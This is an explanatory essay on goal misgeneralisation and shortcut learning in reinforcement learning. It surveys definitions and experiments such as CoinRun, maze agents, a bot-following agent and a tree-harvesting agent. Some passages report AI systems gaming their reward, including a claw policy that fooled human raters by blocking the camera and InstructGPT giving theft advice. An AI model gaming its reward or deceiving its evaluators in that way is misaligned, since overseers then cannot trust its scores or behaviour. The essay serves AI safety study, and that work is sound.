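# Goal misgeneralisation from shortcuts in reinforcement learning, and why high reward does not show correct reasoning

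## Outcome rewards, shortcuts and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. A system can score well in training for a reason its designers did not intend, because some feature of the training situations happened to accompany success. This can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which the system meets a situation where that feature no longer matches the designers' goal and still acts skilfully, but pursues the wrong goal. AI safety researchers study the problem because the scores do not reveal it. A correlation in the training data is enough to cause it, as an example using primary-school arithmetic can show.

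### Policies and rewards

A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The thermostat reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, heating a cold room earns more than heating a warm one, and the policy settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise". Training supplies only the rewards, not this rule, and a different rule that earned the same reward would have done equally well in training.

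For a language model the actions are pieces of text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out the standard description: the policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training samples responses to a prompt, assigns each a reward, and shifts the model's parameters so that the better-rewarded responses become more likely. The quantity that this procedure pushes up is the expected reward,

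J = E[r(x, y)],

which is the average of the reward r over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the model. Some recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but the reward is the only term that concerns the task.

Since J is an average, it depends on which prompts go into it. The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the aim of training as maximising expected reward over that distribution. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, a type of question that makes up 2% of training can move the average by at most 0.02, and a type that never appears can't move it at all. Situations that were absent from training, or very rare in it, are off-distribution, and a policy's behaviour in them is a by-product of what it learned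 elsewhere.

### Paying for the final answer

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final result, whereas a process reward scores the intermediate steps. The most important current use of outcome rewards is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on automatically checked final answers. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe for language models, in which a program compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Lambert, who worked on that project, illustrates the check with the sum of the primes below 20. The model can write any working before it puts its final number in a box. A simple text search pulls out the number, Lambert writes, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and if the number is 77, the reward is 1. For programming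 tasks, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, its first model, which earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Nothing constrained the content of the reasoning. For each question, training sampled 16 answers and scored each by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If 12 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. The score applies to the whole response, so training makes every part of a correct answer more likely, whether it is a sound deduction, a lucky guess or an irrelevant aside. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

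DeepSeek did not supervise the model's reasoning because it suspected that human-written reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. It had also observed that learned reward models, including ones that grade steps, could be exploited in long training runs. Others took the same approach. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant method for the later training of large reasoning models, and Lambert, in the November 2026 version of the textbook, treats reinforcement learning as an essential part of training at the leading laboratories.

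The method works, and the gains often carry over to questions outside the training set. But Lambert writes that sampling answers and reinforcing the correct ones raises the likelihood of behaviours that are "correlated with correct answers". Sound reasoning is one of these, but in a given set of questions, other behaviours may also correlate with correct answers.

### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers knew about this problem well before anyone trained language models this way. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases, most of them from image recognition, and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their best-known case is a network that recognises cows in ordinary photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most of the cows in its training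 pictures stood on grass, so detecting grass was a good way to detect cows.

They also built a miniature version in which they controlled every feature. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended rule, even though a person would find it obvious. Testing the network on held-back pictures from the same source would not show which rule it had learned, because all three rules pass.

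In the terms used from here on, shape is the causal feature, the property of a task that determines the right action or answer, in training and outside it. Location is a shortcut: it predicts reward in training but does not determine the right answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, draw the same line for reasoning problems. The arithmetic operations that a question calls for are causal, while variable names, trigger words and sentence length are possible shortcuts. For policies that act in the physical world, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, put the requirement as an equation. Let u be the shape and position of an object that a robot must pick up, v the texture of the background, and a the robot's action. A sound policy satisfies

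P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

meaning that once the object is fixed, the background makes no difference to what the robot does.

Checking whether a policy meets that condition requires an intervention, which means changing one feature of the environment by hand and leaving the others as they were. Observing the policy only shows how it behaves in the combinations of features that happen to occur. If every red object in training sat on a wooden table, a robot that tracks the object and a robot that tracks the table would behave identically, however long someone watched them. To tell them apart, someone has to move the object to another table.

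Geirhos and colleagues tell a story that makes the same point, though it is only an anecdote that one of them heard in conversation in the early 1990s. Rats were finding their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, but they seemed to be using fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Each colour had its own odour, so watching the rats succeed could not show which cue they were using. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart.

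A counterfactual test changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and observes whether behaviour changes. Training on outcome rewards does not include this test unless the training situations happen to contain the needed variation. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the example of a shelving robot whose failures happen to coincide with red shelves. The robot's record of successes and failures fits "avoid red shelves" exactly as well as it fits the true cause. Repainting a few shelves would show whether colour causes the failures, but a robot that learns only from its record does not have that evidence.

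### A thousand arithmetic questions

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 arithmetic questions, each with two answers to choose from. For example, one question is "What is 17 × 24?", and its answers are "408, which is the product of the two numbers" and "398". The reward is always 1 for choosing the correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no labelling errors. The question writers tended to spell out the correct answers more fully, so the longer answer is correct in 980 of the 1,000 questions.

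Consider two policies. One picks the longer answer and never looks at the numbers. It earns an average reward of 0.98. The other does the calculation but slips on 3% of questions, and earns 0.97. On outcome reward alone, the policy that ignores the arithmetic is the better one. If the slips fall evenly across the questions, the expected numbers of correct answers are these:

| Policy | Longer answer right (980 questions) | Longer answer wrong (20 questions) | Total |
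|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer answer | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Calculates, slips on 3% | 950.6 | 19.4 | 970 |

Calculating earns 19.4 more points than going by length on the 20 awkward questions but 29.4 fewer on the ordinary ones, because there are so many of them. A learner that goes by length with probability q and calculates otherwise has an expected reward of 0.98q + 0.97(1 − q), or 0.97 + 0.01q. Each increase in its reliance on length therefore raises the expected reward slightly, all the way to q = 1.

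With these numbers, a learner does no better by combining the two methods, such as by calculating first and using length as a check, than by using length alone. The choice between them matters only when they disagree, and in those cases length is right 29.4 times on average and the calculation 19.4 times. The best way to combine them is therefore to go with length every time, which is the same as the first policy.

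The result does depend on the slips. A policy that calculates with an error rate below 2% beats the shortcut, and one that never slips earns 1.00. So a training set like this one does create some pressure towards real arithmetic, but that pressure comes entirely from 20 questions. A learner that starts out bad at arithmetic must improve a lot before its calculations are more reliable than the correlation with length and earn more reward than the shortcut.

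Both policies then answer questions whose author ignored length, so the longer answer is right half the time. The first policy's reward drops to 0.50, the same as random guessing, while the second still earns 0.97. This reverses their ranking from training, although neither policy has changed and the reward is as accurate as before.

In the original set, an investigator who saw only the average of 0.98 could not tell what the policy was doing. The individual mistakes would at least give a strong hint, because all 20 were on the awkward questions, where the shorter answer was correct.

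Now suppose the hint is removed and the longer answer is correct in all 1,000 questions. Choosing by length is then reward-sufficient, meaning that it is enough by itself to earn the maximum reward, and so is flawless calculation. A policy that scores 1.00 could be using either method, because both choose the correct answer to every question. A policy that calculated on some questions and chose by length on the rest would also score 1.00. The record of rewards has probability 1 whether the policy calculates or goes by length, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An investigator who thought calculation three times as likely as length before seeing the record should therefore think the same afterwards, and ten thousand more questions of this kind would not change that.

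Making the correct answer shorter than the wrong one separates the two policies. For 17 × 24, the correct answer becomes "408" and the wrong one becomes "398, which is the product of the two numbers". The arithmetic stays the same. With every question changed this way, the perfect calculator still scores 1.00, while the policy that picks the longer answer scores 0. The training set lacked questions like these, and someone has to suspect length in order to write them. That is easy in an example built around length, but in a real training set the shortcut could be any of a great many features, including some that no person would notice.

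A perfect score on the thousand questions therefore does not settle what the learner will pursue when features that always appeared together in training are separated, or what, if anything, its high reward shows about the reasoning that led to it.

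## What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a capability failure, in which an agent behaves incompetently off-distribution and pursues no particular goal. A robot that stalls in an unfamiliar room shows a capability failure, while one that crosses the room competently but stops in the wrong place may show goal misgeneralisation. The term is hard to define precisely because nobody can read a goal off a neural network's parameters, and almost any mistake can be described as success at some odd goal.

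The idea of goal misgeneralisation predates the term. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers trained networks that are themselves optimisers, searching for whatever scores well on an objective of their own. It calls the problem of making that objective match the training objective "inner alignment". Later definitions are based on behaviour and do not require an internal search, so they also apply to networks whose workings nobody understands.

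### Three definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of a policy's behaviour. They treat the policy either as an agent, best described by the reward it is optimising, or as a device, best described by a list of which action follows which input. They took this distinction from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who use the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the target" describe it about equally simply.

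Let τ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one run. The two explanations give it these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the agent formula, R is a candidate reward function. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight R gets before anyone looks at the behaviour, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. A common choice makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Summing over the candidates, weighted by the prior, gives the probability of the behaviour assuming the policy has some goal. The device formula does the same with fixed policies d in place of goals, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that running d produces τ.

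On this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ), on average over the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule then ranks the goals it may be pursuing:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, with trajectories that they generated by rule instead of training a policy. In one set, the goal had moved but the policy still took the shortest path to the goal's old location. The negative logarithm of the trajectories' probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. This made them several million times more probable under the agent mixture, and the resulting probability of an agent was 0.9999. Another set imitated a policy that had memorised a single path and moved at random when it started anywhere else. The figures for this set were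 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent fell to about 0.07. The formula therefore works on cases built to be clear. Langosco and colleagues did not compute it for their game-playing agents, and they acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well. They say a model misgeneralises its goal if, in a new setting, it keeps the capabilities that the designers' intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal and not the intended one.

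The strictest version comes from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the environment as a network of causally linked variables, which include the agent's decisions and a utility function U that stands for the training objective. The agent must be optimal for U on every training distribution. On the new distributions it must be optimal for some other utility function Ũ, while doing very badly by U:

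E[U | π] ≪ E[U | π*]

where π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for U.

These definitions can classify the same policy differently. In the arithmetic example, the learner that always picked the longer answer scored 0.98 in training, while flawless calculation would have scored 1.00. The learner was therefore not optimal, so Friedl and colleagues' definition excludes it, even if it always chose by length afterwards. The other two definitions do not require optimality. Since trained policies are rarely optimal on complicated tasks, it seems best to read the requirement as an idealisation that makes theorems possible.

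Requiring only that a policy be optimal for some other utility function is also a very weak condition, because every policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome. Friedl and colleagues' notion of a "substantially divergent" utility function, one whose optimal policies all do very badly by U in some situation, excludes this case. But it doesn't exclude a robot that topples into a pit, because the robot's behaviour is optimal for the goal of ending up in the pit, and that goal is substantially divergent. The prior in Langosco and colleagues' formula deals with this problem in principle, because it should give little weight to a goal made up to fit the behaviour. Shah and colleagues' capability requirement also deals with it. If no brief tuning would get the robot across the room, its fall is a capability failure, whatever goal it happens to satisfy.

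Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues never say what counts as low reward, and that Shah and colleagues give no value to compare it with. Friedl and colleagues compare a policy with the best possible one, but a policy can fall far short of the best and still be useful. Marklund and colleagues instead use as their baseline the value of what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. A game character that runs past a coin earns nothing, but it would also have earned nothing by not playing, so it can be a textbook case of goal misgeneralisation without doing any damage.

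### Two conditions that are not enough

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the policy to learn skills that still work in new situations. Without that variety, reinforcement learning tends to produce a memorised sequence of moves that fails off-distribution, so the policy has no skills to apply to the wrong goal. Second, there must be a proxy goal, meaning a different goal whose pursuit earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training, and pursuing it must lead to different behaviour in the new situations.

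Both conditions can hold without goal misgeneralisation. When the longer answer was correct in every arithmetic question, length was a perfect proxy, but a learner could still have learned to calculate. The conditions make a proxy available, but whether the network learns it depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to arrive at some rules more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often.

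They also concede that the conditions are weak, because nearly every real-world problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. It would be reassuring if a system did not meet one of the conditions, but few systems of practical interest will fall outside them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training situations cannot distinguish two sufficiently different goals, a training method that does not favour any of the equally good policies may produce one that misgeneralises.

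### When the reward is wrong

In specification gaming, the reward itself is flawed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The policy instead learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and its supervisors gave it high reward because it looked like grasping.

Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The claw policy scores well, whereas a policy that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly, because the reward was right but the policy pursues a different goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that both faults can occur in one system, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and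 the system may then generalise badly from it.

The check also works only if the reward stays correct in the new situation. Suppose the evaluator (whatever assigns the reward) makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A policy that aims at the evaluator's approval would then score well off-distribution too, and the check would classify it as specification gaming even though every reward it received in training was correct. Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about this case.

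### When there may be no goal

A shortcut can also produce bad behaviour that no goal helps to explain. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a small maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the end of the same colour. The correct end gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1, and each step gives −0.1 to discourage delay. Once the agent has learned to go up for green and down for purple, its position carries the same information as the signal, so it can forget the signal after the first move.

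To test whether agents did forget, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made the agents slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. Agents that had mastered the original maze could no longer choose the correct end. In a counterfactual test, the researchers also fed the network the same history with the signal's colour swapped, and found that the trained policy ignored information the task required.

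They call the cause policy confounding, because the policy itself creates the misleading correlation. Whenever the agent follows its usual routes, arriving at the green end means that the signal was green, so the reward there is always +1. If an experimenter puts the agent at the green end by hand, the signal could have been either colour. With do( ) marking an intervention, as opposed to an observation,

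R^π(location = green end) = +1, but R^π(do(location = green end)) = +1 or −1.

In general, the features a policy relies on are confounded if setting them to certain values by hand leads to different rewards or next states than observing those values occur naturally.

The learning curves fit this account. Reward in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to one route for each colour. When random moves replaced 20% of the agents' choices during training, reward did not fall later, presumably because the agents kept seeing what happens off their usual routes. Random moves were not enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

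After slipping on the ice, the agent heads for the green end from the upper path and the purple end from the lower one. The definition in Friedl and colleagues would accept this as a goal, because someone could write a utility function that rewards exactly this behaviour. But a list of one move per location already describes the behaviour completely, and Suau and colleagues call it a habit.

Policy confounding and goal misgeneralisation can still overlap, because confounding explains where a shortcut came from, and a shortcut with that origin may still produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that fetches coffee and makes photocopies. When the corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room, where it has only ever gone to make copies, and returns with a copy instead of coffee. The robot's usual routes created this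 habit too, but it found a detour, operated a machine and delivered the result, so it is tempting to describe it as pursuing copies.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent starts ten steps to the left of the end of a dead-end corridor and takes ten steps to the right. It may be heading for the end, or it may just move right wherever the end is. Orseau and colleagues give formulas for deciding between these explanations, but the answer depends on the observer.

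Under the habit explanation, the device has four possible moves and sees an empty square ahead each time. Averaged over every way of dividing probability among the four moves, the chance of ten moves to the right is 1/286. Under the agent explanation, an agent heading for the end moves right every time unless it makes an error. Averaging over all error rates from 0 to 1 gives a chance of 1/11, which is then multiplied by the prior weight on this particular goal. If the observer considers four possible goals equally likely, and the other three lie behind the agent, the result is 1/44, which favours the agent explanation by a factor of 6.5. With 400 possible goals, roughly one for each square of the grid in the earlier test, the result is 1/4,400, which favours the habit explanation by a factor of 15. For the same ten steps, the two explanations tie at 26 possible goals, and a larger number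 favours the habit.

The prior matters less when behaviour is more complicated. Orseau and colleagues found that their method overwhelmingly classified a system running in circles as a device. It did the same for one that followed walls, even though "it wants to avoid walls" sounds like a natural description. The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin that had earned it reward in training. It had to get past enemies and obstacles on the way, which a policy that only pressed "right" could not have done. Unlike a short list of reactions, a goal explains why many different sequences of moves lead to the same place.

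We can know that a policy has a wrong goal without knowing which one. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues consider it enough, for their purposes, that a plausible proxy goal exists, and Shah and colleagues accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. This is reasonable for diagnosing a failure after the fact but much less useful for predicting the next one, because the two CoinRun goals would lead to different actions if the wall were moved.

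It is even harder to say whether a classifier has a goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal corresponds to the reward. A classifier gives each picture one label and takes no further action. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location could be described as a device that labels by location or as an agent that wants its label to match the location. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so only the priors can separate them. Shah and colleagues do count image classifiers as possible cases of goal misgeneralisation. The learner that picks the longer of two answers is in the same position as a classifier, and its reliance on length is a goal mostly in a figurative sense. The term is less figurative for a language model that works through a long task with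 tools, since such a model can run into obstacles and find ways round them.

Skill and goal can also be hard to separate in planning agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that generate their own targets and estimate which ones they can reach. Making that estimate is a capability, but an error in it can lead the agent to favour a bad target.

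### Whether talk of goals adds anything

One could accept all of this and still object that the word "goal" adds nothing. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong feature, just as the star-and-moon network did, and machine-learning researchers already had a name for that. Suau and colleagues similarly describe the agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments as using features of the environment as proxies for choosing actions, without mentioning goals. The objection seems right for classifiers and one-shot answers.

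There is some evidence that goals help predict the behaviour of policies that act over many steps. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. Afterwards, they had each agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For each agent, they assigned every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores gave the odds of the agent choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest, although training had not required the agents' choices to be this consistent.

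The scores depended on features, and more on shape than on colour, so the sceptic can correctly reply that a network with fixed weights on shape and colour would also choose consistently. But "learned the wrong feature" then has to include both a stable ranking of outcomes and the skill to reach the preferred one, which together are most of what "goal" means here.

The distinction also affects how much harm a failure can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. For example, the second robot can plan around an obstacle that would stop the first.

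Ngo and colleagues show that capability failures and goal misgeneralisation also have different remedies. They consider a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a state will bring. Improving the transition model would normally reduce capability failures, because the policy can better predict the results of its actions. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse. For example, a delivery robot that has the wrong address and often gets lost will arrive at the wrong address more often if it has a better map.

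## Experiments in which agents pursued the wrong goal

Most of the direct evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from small neural networks that learned to play video games or solve mazes. Experimenters control every object in these worlds, so they can make a proxy goal earn the same reward as the intended goal in training, then test the agents where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Most of the agents learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and received only screen pixels as input.

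### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They inferred that its proxy goal was to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

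An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible. The trained agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no influence. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

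When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. Awkward questions also made up 2% of training in the earlier arithmetic example, but they were too few to overcome the shortcut because the learner that calculated lost points on the ordinary questions. An agent loses no reward by heading for the coin on an ordinary CoinRun level, so a few unusual levels can determine which goal it learns. In the replication, agents learned to find coins anywhere when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general risk that pursuing the wrong goal remains approximately optimal if situations that distinguish the two goals are rare in training.

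### Moving right or moving to the wall

Every level ended in a wall, so the agent's behaviour fit "go to the wall" as well as "move right". To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

In the same experiment, the agent's actor and critic learned different goals. PPO trains the actor to choose actions and the critic to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation. The actor learns to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the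 estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent continued past it. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

This difference had no effect in training because the agent could not get past the wall. However, someone who examined only the critic would wrongly predict what the agent will do. Langosco and colleagues point out that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even if a critic had learned the correct values.

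In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the agent's network registers the coin. Whenever a CoinRun agent was uncertain what to do, it could ask for help from an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins. The agent rarely asked when it came across the coin. It asked most often at the far-right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and did worse than it would have by asking at random moments.

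Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. When this policy received the screen image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. A version that received only the CoinRun agent's internal representation of the screen called more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It tended to call near ledges, where the coin often lay. Information about the coin's position would have been very useful to this policy, so its failure to use any suggests that the representation contained none.

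This evidence is indirect, and other CoinRun networks may differ, but it counts against the idea that the agent considers the coin and prefers to go right. The agent may have learned to play without taking the coin into account, since ignoring it never reduced its reward in training.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze, where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it to random places, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a larger region around the corner, up to 16 squares across. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese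 was. This differs from the 2% result in CoinRun, probably because a random coin could be far from the end of the level, whereas heading up and to the right still helped the mouse reach cheese in an enlarged corner.

In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was not a clue. It then faced mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape. Whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward was equally consistent with "reach lines" and "reach yellow things".

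In the last of these games, the agent collects keys, uses each one to open a chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and finding keys was the main difficulty. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

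The inferred proxy goal was to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Collecting keys earned no reward in itself, so unlike moving right in CoinRun, it was never equivalent to the intended goal. But it was a necessary step towards the reward, and the agent could complete it more often than the full task. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

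### A harmful guide and a vanishing forest

In another example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent moved through a three-dimensional landscape and had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order.

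Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. They inferred that its proxy goal was to follow the bot. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem, but in training it had never needed to use those rewards to judge whether to follow the bot.

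When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it lost the agent much less reward than following the harmful guide, because standing still carries almost no penalty. The example is also less artificial than most, because other researchers had built the agent to study learning from others, not to produce goal misgeneralisation. They also separately trained the agent to predict its partner's position, which may have made it pay more attention to the partner, although following earned no reward in itself.

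A tree-harvesting agent created its own change of situation. It lived on a 10 by 10 grid with up to ten trees and earned 1 for each tree that it chopped down. With n trees standing, the probability of a new tree growing at each step was

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

A new tree appears with probability 0.3 when there are ten trees, about 0.09 when there is one, and one in a million when there are none. The best policy is therefore to chop fewer trees when they are scarce. The agent learned continuously, without environment resets.

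The agent in Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping experiment was at first so bad at chopping that there were nearly always about ten trees, and any improvement in its chopping raised its reward. It became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, neither the forest nor the agent's reward recovered. Just before the collapse, the agent's experience had been consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible, and its behaviour was too close to chopping as fast as possible. This could also be called ordinary inexperience, since the agent learned from every step, but the reward was correct throughout, and the agent had evidence against its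 policy only after the trees were gone.

A milder problem arose on another grid, where agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful throughout. In longer episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters and no longer needed shields, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting them at the expense of apples. They collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so the proxy had only partly replaced the intended goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

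Shah and colleagues found a related failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without using reinforcement learning. Their prompt contained an instruction to give an expression's value once all the variables were known, and ten worked examples with expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns and showed the computer requesting both values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. The inferred goal was to ask at least one question before answering, which fitted all ten examples.

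InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback, is a doubtful example of goal misgeneralisation. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured such advice. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct. They also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

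### Inside a maze-solving network

Researchers inferred all of these goals from behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was within the 5 by 5 region in the top right corner. They tested the network on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, so the mouse had to choose between them.

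The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "it learned to go to the corner" is too simple a description of this network. A statistical model predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The model used the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese, and the distance between those last two points along the maze's paths. Straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for path length, so cheese that was visually close attracted the mouse even if the route was long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

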